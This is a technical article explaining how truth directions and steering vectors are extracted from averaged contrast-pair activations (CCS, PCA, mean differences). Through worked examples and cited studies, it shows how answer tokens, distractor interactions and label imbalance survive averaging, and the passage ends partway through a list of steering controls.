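# Non-target features that survive averaging over contrast pairs

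## Contrast pairs and the directions extracted from them

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal activations that separates true statements from false ones. Researchers look for one because a model's output does not reliably reflect the information inside it. A model trained to imitate human text will repeat human misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may make errors that the raters cannot detect. If the activations still separate true from false, an observer could get the answer from them instead. Researchers usually start with contrast pairs, which are two texts built from the same item that differ in one intended respect. They subtract one text's activations from the other's and pool the differences over many items, hoping that everything except truth cancels out.

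### Activations, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers, usually thousands, called an activation. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) illustrate their method with the film review "I loved this movie." They ask whether its sentiment is positive or negative and append the answer "positive". The activation at that final word depends on that word and all the text before it. It may reflect that the last word is "positive", that the text is about a film, that the reviewer was pleased and perhaps that the answer is correct.

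A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, and a direction is a vector in that space. Most work in this area assumes that models represent features linearly, so that changing a feature's value moves the activation along one direction. Researchers test this assumption with a linear probe, whose weights form a direction. The probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1 with a logistic function.

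A probe's accuracy depends on where the researcher puts the threshold between "true" and "false". AUROC doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the probe ranks a random true item above a random false one. An AUROC of 1 means the probe separates the items perfectly, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means it separates them perfectly but in reverse.

The researcher must also choose a layer. Burns and colleagues used the last token's activation in the last layer by default, though the middle layers worked better for two of their six models. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probes for true and false statements are most accurate in the middle layers across all its models and datasets.

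The word "direction" can refer to either of two vectors. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) defines the truth direction as the normal of a flat boundary between true and false activations, which is the vector at right angles to that boundary. The word could also mean the shift in an activation that would make the model treat a false text as true. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, show that the normal and the shift coincide when the model represents other features at right angles to truth, and can differ when it does not.

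### Building and subtracting a pair

To turn the film review into a contrast pair, the researcher writes the same question twice, ending one half of the pair with "positive" and the other with "negative". The difference vector is the activation of one half minus that of the other. Subtracting removes whatever the model represents identically in both halves, such as the subject of the film or the length of the review. Burns and colleagues name two prominent differences that remain: the halves end in different words, and one is true while the other is false.

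A single difference vector also contains much that is specific to the item, such as how the word "positive" interacts with the phrasing of this review, so researchers pool many pairs. Burns and colleagues drew 1,000 items from each of nine datasets and 500 from a tenth, and put them into about nine prompt templates per dataset, so that the result would depend less on any one wording of the question. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) argue in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* that varying only the answer and keeping the rest of the prompt constant should isolate the target while confounding variables cancel, and that using hundreds of diverse pairs should reduce the remaining noise. Pooling can still fail to separate the target from everything else.

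### The order of subtraction

In a yes-minus-no pair, the researcher subtracts the "no" half from the "yes" half, where "yes" and "no" stand for any two fixed answers. With reviews, for example, the researcher subtracts the "negative" half from the "positive" half every time, which requires no labels. In a true-minus-false pair, the researcher subtracts the false half from the true half, and so must already know which half is true.

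The order of subtraction determines which feature survives averaging. Suppose that changing the answer word contributes a vector *a* to a difference, that changing from false to true contributes a vector *v*, and that the two add. For "I loved this movie." the "positive" half is true, so the yes-minus-no difference is *a* + *v*. For a hostile review the "positive" half is false, so the difference is *a* − *v*. The two differences average to *a*, which contains only the effect of the answer word. Subtracting the false half from the true half instead gives *a* + *v* for the first review and −*a* + *v* for the second, which average to *v*, the effect of truth.

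With equal numbers of favourable and hostile reviews, a plain average recovers the truth direction only in true-minus-false pairs. A researcher without labels has to subtract *a* first. The remaining differences are +*v* for some reviews and −*v* for others, so they average to zero but all lie on one line, which the researcher can find by looking at their spread.

### The mean of differences

For true-minus-false pairs the simplest extraction method is the average:

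direction = (1/*n*) × Σ (activation of true half − activation of false half)

where *n* is the number of pairs. When the pairs carry equal weight, this equals the mean of all the true activations minus the mean of all the false ones, as *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) notes. Matching the halves therefore does no special work in the arithmetic. Its benefit is that both groups contain exactly the same reviews, so that a difference in subject matter between the groups cannot leak into the result.

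Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, computed such a difference of means from simple statements, for example that a named city lies in a named country. They prefer it to logistic regression, the standard way of fitting a linear probe to labels, because it still recovers the truth direction when the statements also vary in an unrelated feature whose direction is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts its weights to reduce interference from that feature and so misses the truth direction. In their experiments, the difference of means classified statements about as well as other probes did, and intervening along it had a stronger causal effect on the model's output.

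Panickssery and colleagues use the same average for steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model writes. Their pairs are multiple-choice questions that end in the letter "A" or "B". They subtract the activations for the letter that does not match a behaviour, such as hallucination, from the activations for the letter that does. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, adding the hallucination vector raised the average probability of the hallucinated answer from 0.54 to 0.78, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.42. An earlier technique, Activation Addition, used a single pair, according to the survey of methods in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Averaging over many pairs remains common. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026), for example, applies it to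 pairs of ambiguous and clear inputs.

### Normalisation and the top principal component

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, called the top principal component. When applied to difference vectors, PCA picks out the most salient feature, meaning the one that accounts for most of their variance. PCA would be of little use on yes-minus-no pairs if the answer word still interfered, so Burns and colleagues first normalise the activations. They subtract the average activation of all the "yes" halves from each "yes" half, then do the same for the "no" halves with their own average. This removes the constant vector *a* and makes the normalised differences average exactly zero.

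They do this separately for each template. They also rescale the activations, though they report that the method works without rescaling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, rescale by the standard deviation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes normalisation as removing the most salient difference within the pairs, which is the wording, in the hope that knowledge is the next most salient. After normalising, Burns and colleagues take the top component of the differences and sort the items into two groups by whether they fall above or below zero on it.

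*Representation Engineering* (2023) also runs PCA on difference vectors and reports that between 5 and 128 stimuli typically suffice. When it compares an experimental prompt with a reference prompt, it reverses the order of subtraction in every second pair. PCA ordinarily subtracts the mean before measuring variance, which would remove any component shared by all the differences. Reversing half of the pairs gives that component opposite signs across pairs, so it contributes to the variance instead. Yes-minus-no pairs don't need this reversal for truth, because the correct answer is yes for some reviews and no for others.

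### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is the method that Burns and colleagues put forward as their main contribution. It trains a linear probe on normalised yes-minus-no pairs, without labels, so that the two halves of each pair receive confident and opposite answers. Write *p*⁺ for the probability of truth that the probe assigns to the "yes" half and *p*⁻ for the probability it assigns to the "no" half. The loss for one pair is the sum of two terms:

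consistency loss = (*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of *p*⁺ and *p*⁻)²

Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over all pairs as small as possible. The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that answers 0.5 to everything would satisfy it, and the confidence term penalises that solution. Some sample values:

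| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The trained probe answers a question by averaging *p*⁺ with 1 − *p*⁻. Burns and colleagues train it ten times from random starting weights and keep the run with the lowest loss.

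Besides ruling out the answer 0.5, the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, according to Schouten and Bloem. They removed each term in turn, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and a version of the confidence term that treats both answers symmetrically. On statements about cities, full CCS reached 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98% and the consistency term alone 70%. The pull towards high-variance directions makes CCS similar to PCA. For any direction, the variance of the difference between the two halves' scores equals the variance of the "yes" scores plus the variance of the "no" scores, minus twice their covariance. The top component therefore also favours directions on which the halves score far from the average and on opposite sides of it.

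The methods still give different results on some data. When Schouten and Bloem read activations at the answer word, the top component and CCS both scored 99% on the city statements. At the full stop after it, CCS scored 98% but the top component fell to 51%. The second component scored 97% there, so truth was still present, but another feature varied more. CCS's accuracy can also depend heavily on its random start. On a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, its accuracy at the answer word ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starts. EleutherAI, a research group that built a successor to the top-component method, also warns that CCS varies widely between runs, datasets and models.

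### Choosing the sign

The top two rows of the table have the same loss. CCS does not determine whether a high score means "true" or "false", and the sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so the researcher has to set the sign afterwards.

Burns and colleagues score both assignments against the correct answers and report the better one. Farquhar and colleagues do the same and call this step truth-disambiguation. It uses only one bit of information from the labels, but accuracy on that test set can then never fall below 50%. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues sketch a way to do without labels. If two statements land in different groups, one is true and the other is false, so the statement that joins them with "and" must be false, and whichever group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the model can evaluate such compound statements.

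The sign of a direction is easy to set when the order of some pairs is known. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) extracts a direction from slow and fast reasoning, averages the scores of the slow-to-fast differences, and multiplies the direction by −1 if the average is negative.

### The original claims

In results published in December 2022, Burns and colleagues compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot answering, in which the model answers without worked examples and its answers are then adjusted so that half go each way. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate and calibrated zero-shot answering 67.2%. They left a sixth model out of the average because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much between templates. The top principal component reached 70.1%, while logistic regression with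 labels reached 83.7%, so CCS left much of the available information unused.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* tested whether a prefix full of absurd answers would mislead its probe, CCS. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the prefix cut zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The paper takes this as a sign that the activations can stay informative when the output becomes unreliable. However, a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model may just have been reacting to unfamiliar input.

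They concluded from such results that truth is a salient feature and easy to find. Part of the evidence was that CCS needed little data. They trained it on 1, 2, 4 and more pairs, drawing 32 samples of each size, and found that a handful of pairs often worked well and that even one sometimes sufficed, though results differed greatly between datasets. For this test they used the template with the highest zero-shot accuracy, which can only be identified with labels. The success of the top component was further evidence, because it showed that truth often lies along a direction of high variance.

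They argued that the method should find truth rather than something else because truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model are likely to share. Farquhar and colleagues refuted this claim a year later.

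## What an average of differences removes and what it keeps

Pooling many contrast pairs removes some non-target features from the extracted direction and leaves others. Whether a feature remains depends on whether its contributions to the differences cancel on average, and on whether the researcher extracts the direction with a mean or a principal component. The number of pairs does not determine which features remain.

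### Random error and expected differences

Suppose that a researcher draws *N* pairs independently from one source, such as a collection of film reviews put into a single prompt template. Each difference vector has two parts. One is the expected difference *μ*, which is the average over every pair that the source could supply. The other is this particular pair's deviation from *μ*. Averaging gives

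average of *N* differences = *μ* + average of *N* deviations

The deviations point in different directions and partly cancel. If a single deviation has a typical length of *σ*, the average of *N* deviations has a typical length of *σ*/√*N*, so using four times as many pairs halves the random error. The expected difference does not shrink as *N* grows.

A non-target feature survives averaging if it still alters the extracted direction in the limit of infinitely many pairs from the same source. A researcher can check this on paper by setting the feature's strength to zero and seeing whether the limiting direction changes. The result can depend on the extraction method and the source. For example, a feature that survives when all the pairs come from one template may cancel when they come from twenty.

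Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured how fast the random error shrinks as pairs are added. He took 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, computed the mean difference over 500 pairs from each, and compared it with the means of random subsets using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For most datasets the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The subsets came from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures a little, but they are close to what the algebra gives. In the datasets that responded least to steering, the individual differences were on average more than four times as long as their mean. At a ratio of exactly four, the deviations from the mean are √15 times as long as the mean, and the expected cosine is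 about 1/√(1 + 15/*N*), which is 0.93 for 100 pairs and 0.95 for 150.

The same algebra explains why Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, found that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. In a small sample, random deviations make the average longer and turn it away from the true direction. Adding examples reduces both effects.

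### New pairs cancel only what they vary

A stable average can still contain unwanted features. Braun also built steering vectors from seven types of prompt for the same datasets. Some types ended with the answer and others stopped just before it. Some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, or with five worked examples. Vectors from different prompt types had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Yet vectors from the types with an instruction and no appended answer stabilised fastest, and for most datasets 10 pairs gave a cosine above 0.95 with the 500-pair vector. So the mismatch between vectors came from systematic differences between the prompt types, which more pairs of the same type would not have removed. Braun suggests that a model's processing is different before it produces an answer than after it reads one. All seven types steered about equally well on average, so these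 differences matter less for steering than for deciding what a direction represents.

A dataset can also have many pairs but little variety. In Kuli (2026), *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, Kuli played recordings of emotional speech through Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. To get an "angry" direction, he subtracted the average activation for neutral recordings from the average for angry ones. He used 800 recordings per emotion, but from only ten speakers. When he built the directions separately from two groups of five speakers, the two angry directions had a cosine of only 0.65. That was only slightly higher than the 0.60 between one group's angry direction and the other's surprised direction. The two happy directions also had a cosine of 0.60. Kuli attributes about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared speaker identity. For anything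 specific to a speaker, such as how that person's voice changes in anger, the sample size is ten, so averaging reduces the error by a factor of about 3 (√10) rather than 28 (√800).

Prompts written by a language model raise the same problem. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, averaged 500 differences for each of 20 concepts, such as sycophancy or humour. Each set of 500 combined five pairs of contrasting prompts with 100 questions. Across three models, the prompt pair accounted for 16% of the variation in direction, the question for 42%, and the combination of the two for the other 42%. Averaging divides these shares by 5, 100 and 500 respectively. If the five prompt pairs are treated as a random sample of those that could have been written, prompt wording therefore makes up about 86% of the remaining random error.

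Robertson and colleagues concluded that prompt wording has too little effect to matter for steering. In tests on eight concepts, dropping the worst prompt pair lowered their steering score by 0.7 points out of 100, and reweighting the pairs raised it by 0.1. But neither test could reveal a component that all five prompt pairs share, because dropping or reweighting pairs leaves that component in place. Adding questions doesn't remove it either.

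Even a trivial mismatch matters if it recurs in every pair. *Contrastive Projection* (Tuomi, 2026) compared "The hot dog was" with "The cold dog was" in the 2.7-billion-parameter model Phi-2. At layer 20, the difference vector had a length of about 68. Changing only the capital letter in "The hot dog was" produced a difference of about 40. This difference is so large because the first token of a text has an unusually large activation. If one half of every pair began with a lower-case letter, averaging would not reduce this component.

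### A worked example with four features

A small model of an activation makes it possible to calculate exactly which features survive. Suppose that every prompt contains one of two irrelevant words, the distractors, and that the same one appears in both halves of a pair. Code each feature as plus or minus 1:

- *t* is +1 if the text is true and −1 if it is false.
- *s* is +1 if the text ends in "yes" and −1 if it ends in "no".
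- *h* is +1 if the text contains one distractor and −1 if it contains the other.
- *s* × *h*, the interaction feature, is +1 if *s* and *h* match and −1 if they don't.

In this example, truth has a strength of 1, the answer token 3, the distractor 2 and the interaction 1.5, and the four features lie along perpendicular directions. The activation is then (*t*, 3*s*, 2*h*, 1.5*sh*).

Any quantity that depends on two binary features is exactly the sum of a constant, a term for each feature alone, and a term for their product, so the interaction in the example is not an arbitrary addition. The product term is zero only if changing "no" to "yes" has the same effect on the activation whichever distractor is present. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this decomposition, called functional ANOVA, to real activations. The prompts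 named three months, and to continue the pattern the model had to work out the interval between the first two and apply it to the third. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, removing the joint term for the first two months sharply reduced accuracy. The joint terms for the other two pairings also had a clear structure, but removing them had little effect on accuracy. Activations can therefore contain interactions that the model hardly uses for the task, and an extraction method may pick these up too. The example assumes an interaction strength of 1.5, but the strength in a given model has to be measured.

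Now let *a* be +1 if the correct answer is yes and −1 if it is no. The "yes" half is true when *a* is +1, and the "no" half is true when *a* is −1. The two halves and their difference are

"yes" half = (*a*, 3, 2*h*, 1.5*h*)

"no" half = (−*a*, −3, 2*h*, −1.5*h*)

yes-minus-no difference = (2*a*, 6, 0, 3*h*)

The distractor's own component is the same in both halves, so subtraction removes it from every pair. But *h* remains in the last coordinate because the interaction has opposite signs in the two halves. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* derives the same effect in general form and also includes an interaction between truth and the distractor, which the example leaves out for simplicity.

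Suppose *a* and *h* are independent and each is +1 in half of the items. Switching to true-minus-false order multiplies each difference by *a*. The table gives the results for both orders. In its last column, *h* agrees with *a* in 80% of the items instead of being independent of it.

| Feature | Yes-minus-no difference | Mean | Variance after normalisation | True-minus-false difference | Mean, *h* independent of *a* | Mean, 80% agreement |
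|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 2*a* | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer token | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6*a* | 0 | 0 |
| Distractor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 3*h* | 0 | 9 | 3*ah* | 0 | 1.8 |

In yes-minus-no order, the mean is (0, 6, 0, 0), which is the answer token alone. Normalisation removes that constant and leaves (2*a*, 0, 0, 3*h*). The interaction has a variance of 9 and truth has a variance of 4, so the top principal component is the interaction. Sorting the items by their position on this component produces one group for each distractor. Since the distractor is unrelated to the correct answer, this grouping matches the truth for 50% of items. Truth would have been the top component if the interaction had been weaker than 1, the strength of truth.

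In true-minus-false order with *h* independent of *a*, the mean is (2, 0, 0, 0), a pure truth direction. A sample mean needs enough pairs to get close to this, because the answer token and the interaction vary from pair to pair and cancel only on average. With randomly drawn items, the typical cosine with truth is about 0.95 for 100 pairs and above 0.999 for 10,000.

### Survival through the mean

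A feature survives averaging if its expected contribution to the difference is not zero. In true-minus-false pairs, this happens when the feature's contribution to the yes-minus-no difference correlates with the correct answer. In the last column of the table, *ah* is +1 in 80% of the items and −1 in 20%, so it averages 0.6 and the interaction contributes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. The mean becomes (2, 0, 0, 1.8), and its cosine with truth is 2/√(2² + 1.8²), or 0.74. Going from 100 pairs to 10,000 raises the typical cosine only from 0.72 to 0.74. The answer token can also survive when the answers are unbalanced. If yes is correct in 70% of the items, the token contributes 2.4 to the mean, while truth contributes only 2.

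A cosine of 0.74 may sound like a slightly blurred truth direction, but in the example it gives a direction that classifies by the distractor alone. To classify a new pair, the researcher takes its normalised yes-minus-no difference, (2*a*, 0, 0, 3*h*), and multiplies it coordinate by coordinate with the direction. The sum is

score = 2 × 2*a* + 1.8 × 3*h* = 4*a* + 5.4*h*

The *h* term is larger, so the score always has the sign of *h*. The classifier is right in 80% of cases on data like the training set, so it could be mistaken for a decent truth probe. Its accuracy falls to 50% where the distractor is unrelated to the answer and to 20% where the correlation is reversed. The classifier switches from following truth to following the distractor at about 72% agreement between the two. How much damage a surviving feature does therefore depends on how strongly it varies in the data as well as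 on its share of the direction.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured this kind of survival by planting a correlation in the training data. They extracted steering vectors for ten concepts by subtracting the mean over all concepts from the mean for each one. One training set kept the natural mix of topics, and another of equal size drew about 90% of its examples from a single topic cluster. With the skewed set, the steering vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, and its steering score was 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Subtracting the topic component from the vector raised the score to 0.583. This is good evidence that the topic component caused the loss, since the vector was otherwise the same. The problem was easy to diagnose because the researchers knew the topics in advance.

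These were not matched pairs. In matched pairs, a topic shared by both halves can affect the average difference only by interacting with something that differs between them. But matching does not remove a feature that distinguishes the true half from the false half within each pair.

### Survival through the variance

A feature can also survive without being correlated with truth. In principal component analysis, a feature that varies more than truth becomes the first component even if it averages zero. In the example, balancing the distractors against the answers removes the interaction from the true-minus-false mean but leaves its variance in the yes-minus-no differences at 9.

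Im and Li (2025) make the same distinction in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, using an ideal case where the activations of the two texts in every pair differ by the same vector. The mean difference recovers this vector, but the top principal component of the activations does not necessarily point in the same direction.

Robertson and colleagues found that the two directions differ greatly in a real model, Gemma 3 27B. For each of eight concepts, they computed the mean difference for every question, subtracted the overall mean, and extracted the direction along which the questions differed most. This direction had a cosine of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the ordinary steering vector. Steering with it scored 18.8 points lower on their 100-point scale and seemed unable to produce the intended behaviour. The result shows that the largest variation among difference vectors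 can have almost nothing to do with the concept the pairs were meant to isolate. It doesn't count against principal component analysis in general, because they removed the shared component on purpose.

The two routes can operate together. If *h* agrees with *a* in 80% of the items, the top component of the yes-minus-no differences mixes truth and the interaction, and its cosine with truth is 0.46. This component too classifies every item by its distractor and is right in 80% of cases. A direction can therefore score well above chance even if truth determines none of its classifications.

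The best experimental design also depends on the route. If the researcher uses the same distractor in every item, *h* is always +1. The interaction then adds a constant 3 to each yes-minus-no difference, and normalisation removes it along with the answer token. Varying the distractor at random protects the true-minus-false mean but makes the distractor a problem for the top component. However, the researcher can only hold a feature constant if they know about it, and the resulting direction may not carry over to texts with other words.

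### Contrasting one target with several baselines

Averaging can work well when the researcher chooses the pairs so that unwanted features vary. In one such design, which Tuomi calls multi-contrast triangulation, the researcher compares the target with several baselines that all lack the intended feature but differ in other respects, then averages the differences. To isolate the food meaning of "hot dog", for example, Tuomi subtracts the activations for "cold dog", "angry dog", "old dog", "pet dog" and "stray dog" from the activation for "hot dog". Coldness, anger and age each appear in only one of the five differences, so averaging reduces each to a fifth. If the unrelated parts of *N* differences are independent, their average shrinks by a factor of √*N*.

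He reads the result with a logit lens, which multiplies an activation by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. A difference that contains the idea of food should give high scores to food words. At the word "dog" in Pythia-1.4B, the highest food word ranked 17th with the single pair of "hot dog" and "cold dog", and 3rd with the average over five baselines. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it rose from 60th to 20th. In Phi-2 a food word already ranked first with one pair, so averaging could not improve its rank. A linear probe trained on food and animal nouns separated the food and animal senses of "dog" almost perfectly in all three models. The distinction was therefore present in Pythia and Qwen before averaging, and averaging made it easier to read.

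The gain is real, but five baselines cancel less than the design suggests. The average is

"hot dog" − (1/5) × (sum of the five baselines)

The target is the same in every difference, so anything specific to it stays at full strength, including whatever the word "hot" contributes. All five baselines are animals, so the contrast between an animal and a thing survives too. Tuomi reports that the five differences have pairwise cosines of 0.72 to 0.84 and concludes that they reflect the identity of the food and not temperature or emotion. Part of this agreement arises because the differences share a target. Even if the six activations were equally long and all at right angles to one another, the differences would have pairwise cosines of 0.5.

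A separate experiment gives better evidence about which features matter. Tuomi built directions for edibility, being a pet and temperature, and found that the single difference between "hot dog" and "cold dog" contained all three. He then moved the activation for "cold dog" along each direction at layer 20 of Phi-2 and measured how much probability shifted from animal words to food words. Adding edibility alone gave food words a share of 0.03, removing the pet component alone gave 0.01, and doing both gave 0.98. Temperature had no effect. The model's prediction therefore depends on edibility and the pet component together, and a method that isolated edibility perfectly would have missed the pet component.

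The edibility direction comes from a stronger design than triangulation. It is the mean over many edible nouns, such as steak, sausage and burger, minus the mean over objects such as rock, chair and brick. Because both sides vary, the peculiarities of individual foods and individual objects cancel. Features that all the foods share and all the objects lack still survive.

Averaging true-minus-false differences isolates truth if every other feature contributes zero on average. Features that affect both halves of a pair identically cancel in every pair. The rest must be balanced against the label, and the data must contain enough independent examples of whatever varies, whether speakers, templates or words. A researcher can check whether there are enough examples as Kuli did, by building the direction twice from separate sets of speakers or templates and comparing the two directions by cosine.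 A low cosine means that the sets are too small or too different. A high cosine is less conclusive, because both sets may share an unwanted feature, such as a word that tends to accompany the correct answer in every template.

The top component of yes-minus-no pairs represents truth only if truth varies more than any other feature that remains after normalisation. Whether it does depends mainly on how strongly the model represents each feature, which a researcher without labels cannot tell from the size of the component alone.

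## The identity of the answer token

When a researcher builds contrast pairs by appending an answer, one half of each pair always ends in a particular word or letter, such as "yes", "true" or "A", and the other half never does. The answer token is the simplest feature to survive averaging because it contributes the same amount to the yes-minus-no difference for every item. As *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out, pairs that end in a letter differ only in that token. Any other feature the researcher hopes to find, such as truth or refusal, must come from what the model computes about the token in its context.

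### Why more templates do not remove the token

A new template changes the wording of the question, but the same half still ends in "yes". In the worked example, the token adds 6 to the yes-minus-no mean whether the researcher uses one template or a thousand. Varying the answer words helps a little. If some templates end in "yes" or "no" and others in "true" or "false", whatever is specific to each word shrinks in the average. But "yes" and "true" are both affirmative, so averaging does not shrink anything that the model represents about affirmative words in general.

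With balanced answers, normalisation removes the token and leaves truth intact, because each group's average contains the token but no truth. This works only if the token has the same effect throughout the group. Suppose it had a strength of 3 in one template and 5 in another. The token would contribute 6 and 10 to the differences, and subtracting their joint average of 8 would leave −2 and +2. That remainder has a variance of 4, the same as truth's. Researchers can avoid this by normalising each template separately, as Burns and colleagues did.

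### Unequal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers

Averaging true-minus-false differences cancels the token's contribution only if "yes" and "no" are correct equally often. Suppose "yes" is correct for 90% of items. The token then contributes +6 to 90% of the differences and −6 to the other 10%, which averages 4.8. Truth contributes 2, so the mean difference is (2, 4.8, 0, 0), and its cosine with truth is 0.38. The token contributes more than truth when "yes" is correct for more than two thirds of the items.

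The effect of the answer token depends on how the researcher uses the direction. If they score single texts with it, the score is 2*t* + 14.4*s*, which always has the sign of *s*, so every text ending in "yes" is classified as true and every text ending in "no" as false. This is right in 90% of cases on data like the training set and in 50% on balanced data. If they compare the two halves of each pair after normalising a balanced test set, the same direction classifies every item correctly, because normalising removes the token from the activations. Normalising does not help with steering, where adding this vector moves an activation 2.4 times as far along the token direction as along the truth direction.

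### When normalisation deletes truth

Normalisation also works less well when "yes" and "no" are not correct equally often, because subtracting the mean of the "yes" half then removes part of the truth signal. If "yes" is correct for a share *p* of the items, that mean has a truth coordinate of 2*p* − 1, and the variance due to truth in the normalised differences is 16*p*(1 − *p*).

| Items with correct answer "yes" | Token in the true-minus-false mean | Variance of truth after normalisation |
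|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4 |
| 70% | 2.4 | 3.36 |
| 90% | 4.8 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 5.88 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 6 | 0 |

Weaker features can overtake truth as it loses variance. An interaction with a strength of 0.8 has a variance of 2.56, so truth is the top component in balanced data but not when "yes" is correct for 90% of items. At 100%, ending in "yes" and being true are the same property in the training data, and normalisation removes both. A researcher without labels cannot check whether a dataset is balanced, and Burns and colleagues' results do not cover unbalanced data because they balanced the labels in their datasets.

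Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested the prediction on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, both written by language models. Each contrast pair contained a problem and one of its solutions, which was labelled true in one half of the pair and false in the other. They varied the share of correct solutions in the training set from 0% to 100%, and trained CCS and principal-component probes on activations from Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how well each probe ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in a separate test set.

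The algebra predicts that both probes will fail when the training solutions are all correct or all incorrect. They did perform much worse than with balanced data when every solution was correct. But when every solution was incorrect, they performed about as well or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising.

One possible explanation is that the worked example treats truth as either +1 or −1, while the model may represent a graded estimate. Llama had to judge each solution without writing out any reasoning, so its estimate may have been very low for some wrong solutions and close to the middle for others. Normalisation subtracts only the average estimate, so this variation would still lie along the truth direction. The explanation would work only if the estimates varied less for correct solutions. A researcher could check this by training a probe with labels and comparing the spread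 of its scores within each group.

Despite this result, training sets in which the negative answer is always correct can still lead to poor performance. In the same group's test on computer commands, "no" was the correct answer for safe commands, and no method trained on 99% or 100% safe examples exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

### A steering vector that changed the label

A model that always gives the same answer produces the most extreme imbalance. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) asked models whether a hypothesis followed from a premise ("entailment") or conflicted with it ("contradiction"). Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered "entailment" almost every time and detected none of 4,957 contradictions. It correctly inferred that if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, but it also accepted that if Alice is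 married to Bob, Alice is married to Alice.

On the largest version of the dataset, 12 of 18 models detected fewer than 1% of contradictions. Five of those 12 also detected fewer than 10% of entailments, so their failure was not limited to contradictions.

To repair the failure in Llama, Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from 200 contradictions. They averaged the activations for 100 that the model had classified correctly after seeing worked examples, and subtracted the average for 100 that it had classified incorrectly. All the inputs were contradictions, but every success ended in the word "contradiction" and every failure in "entailment", so the difference between success and failure is also the difference between two answer words. They call this the label-outcome confound. It corresponds to the last row of the table above, where the mean contains 6 of the token and 2 of truth.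 The two groups also differ in the worked examples.

They added the vector at layer 13 of 16 while the model generated its answer. When they applied it only to the types of problem that the model had failed, accuracy on those problems rose to 100% and no other answers changed. Similar vectors did the same in three other models. But a vector that made the model answer "contradiction" every time would also have raised accuracy to 100%, because that was the correct answer to all of those problems.

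Yuan and Vlachos then applied the vector to 500 problems whose correct answer was "entailment". Accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the number of false "contradiction" answers rose from 2 to 298. A vector built from the first principal component lowered accuracy almost as much, to 44.2%. Changing the extraction method does not help if the answer word also accounts for most of the variance. They repeated the test on MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentence pairs, with a vector built from the model's failures on that dataset. Accuracy on problems the model had mostly solved before fell from at least 95% to 35.4%.

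### What the controls add

The model wrote some reasoning before its label, and the most informative control added the vector during only one of these two parts. Adding it only at the label reproduced the full recovery on contradictions, while adding it only during the reasoning recovered none. The vector therefore acted on the choice of the final word.

Another control replaced the vector with a constant added to the model's raw score for the target label. On three other reasoning benchmarks, this gave the same accuracy as the vector. For Llama, the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because both interventions changed its answers from all "entailment" to all "contradiction", and any two methods that produce the same answers have the same accuracy.

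Three more controls varied the vector or where it was applied:

- Steering at layer 2 raised accuracy only from 63.4% to 78.9% and turned 3,465 correct answers into errors. This suggests that the vector works best close to the output.
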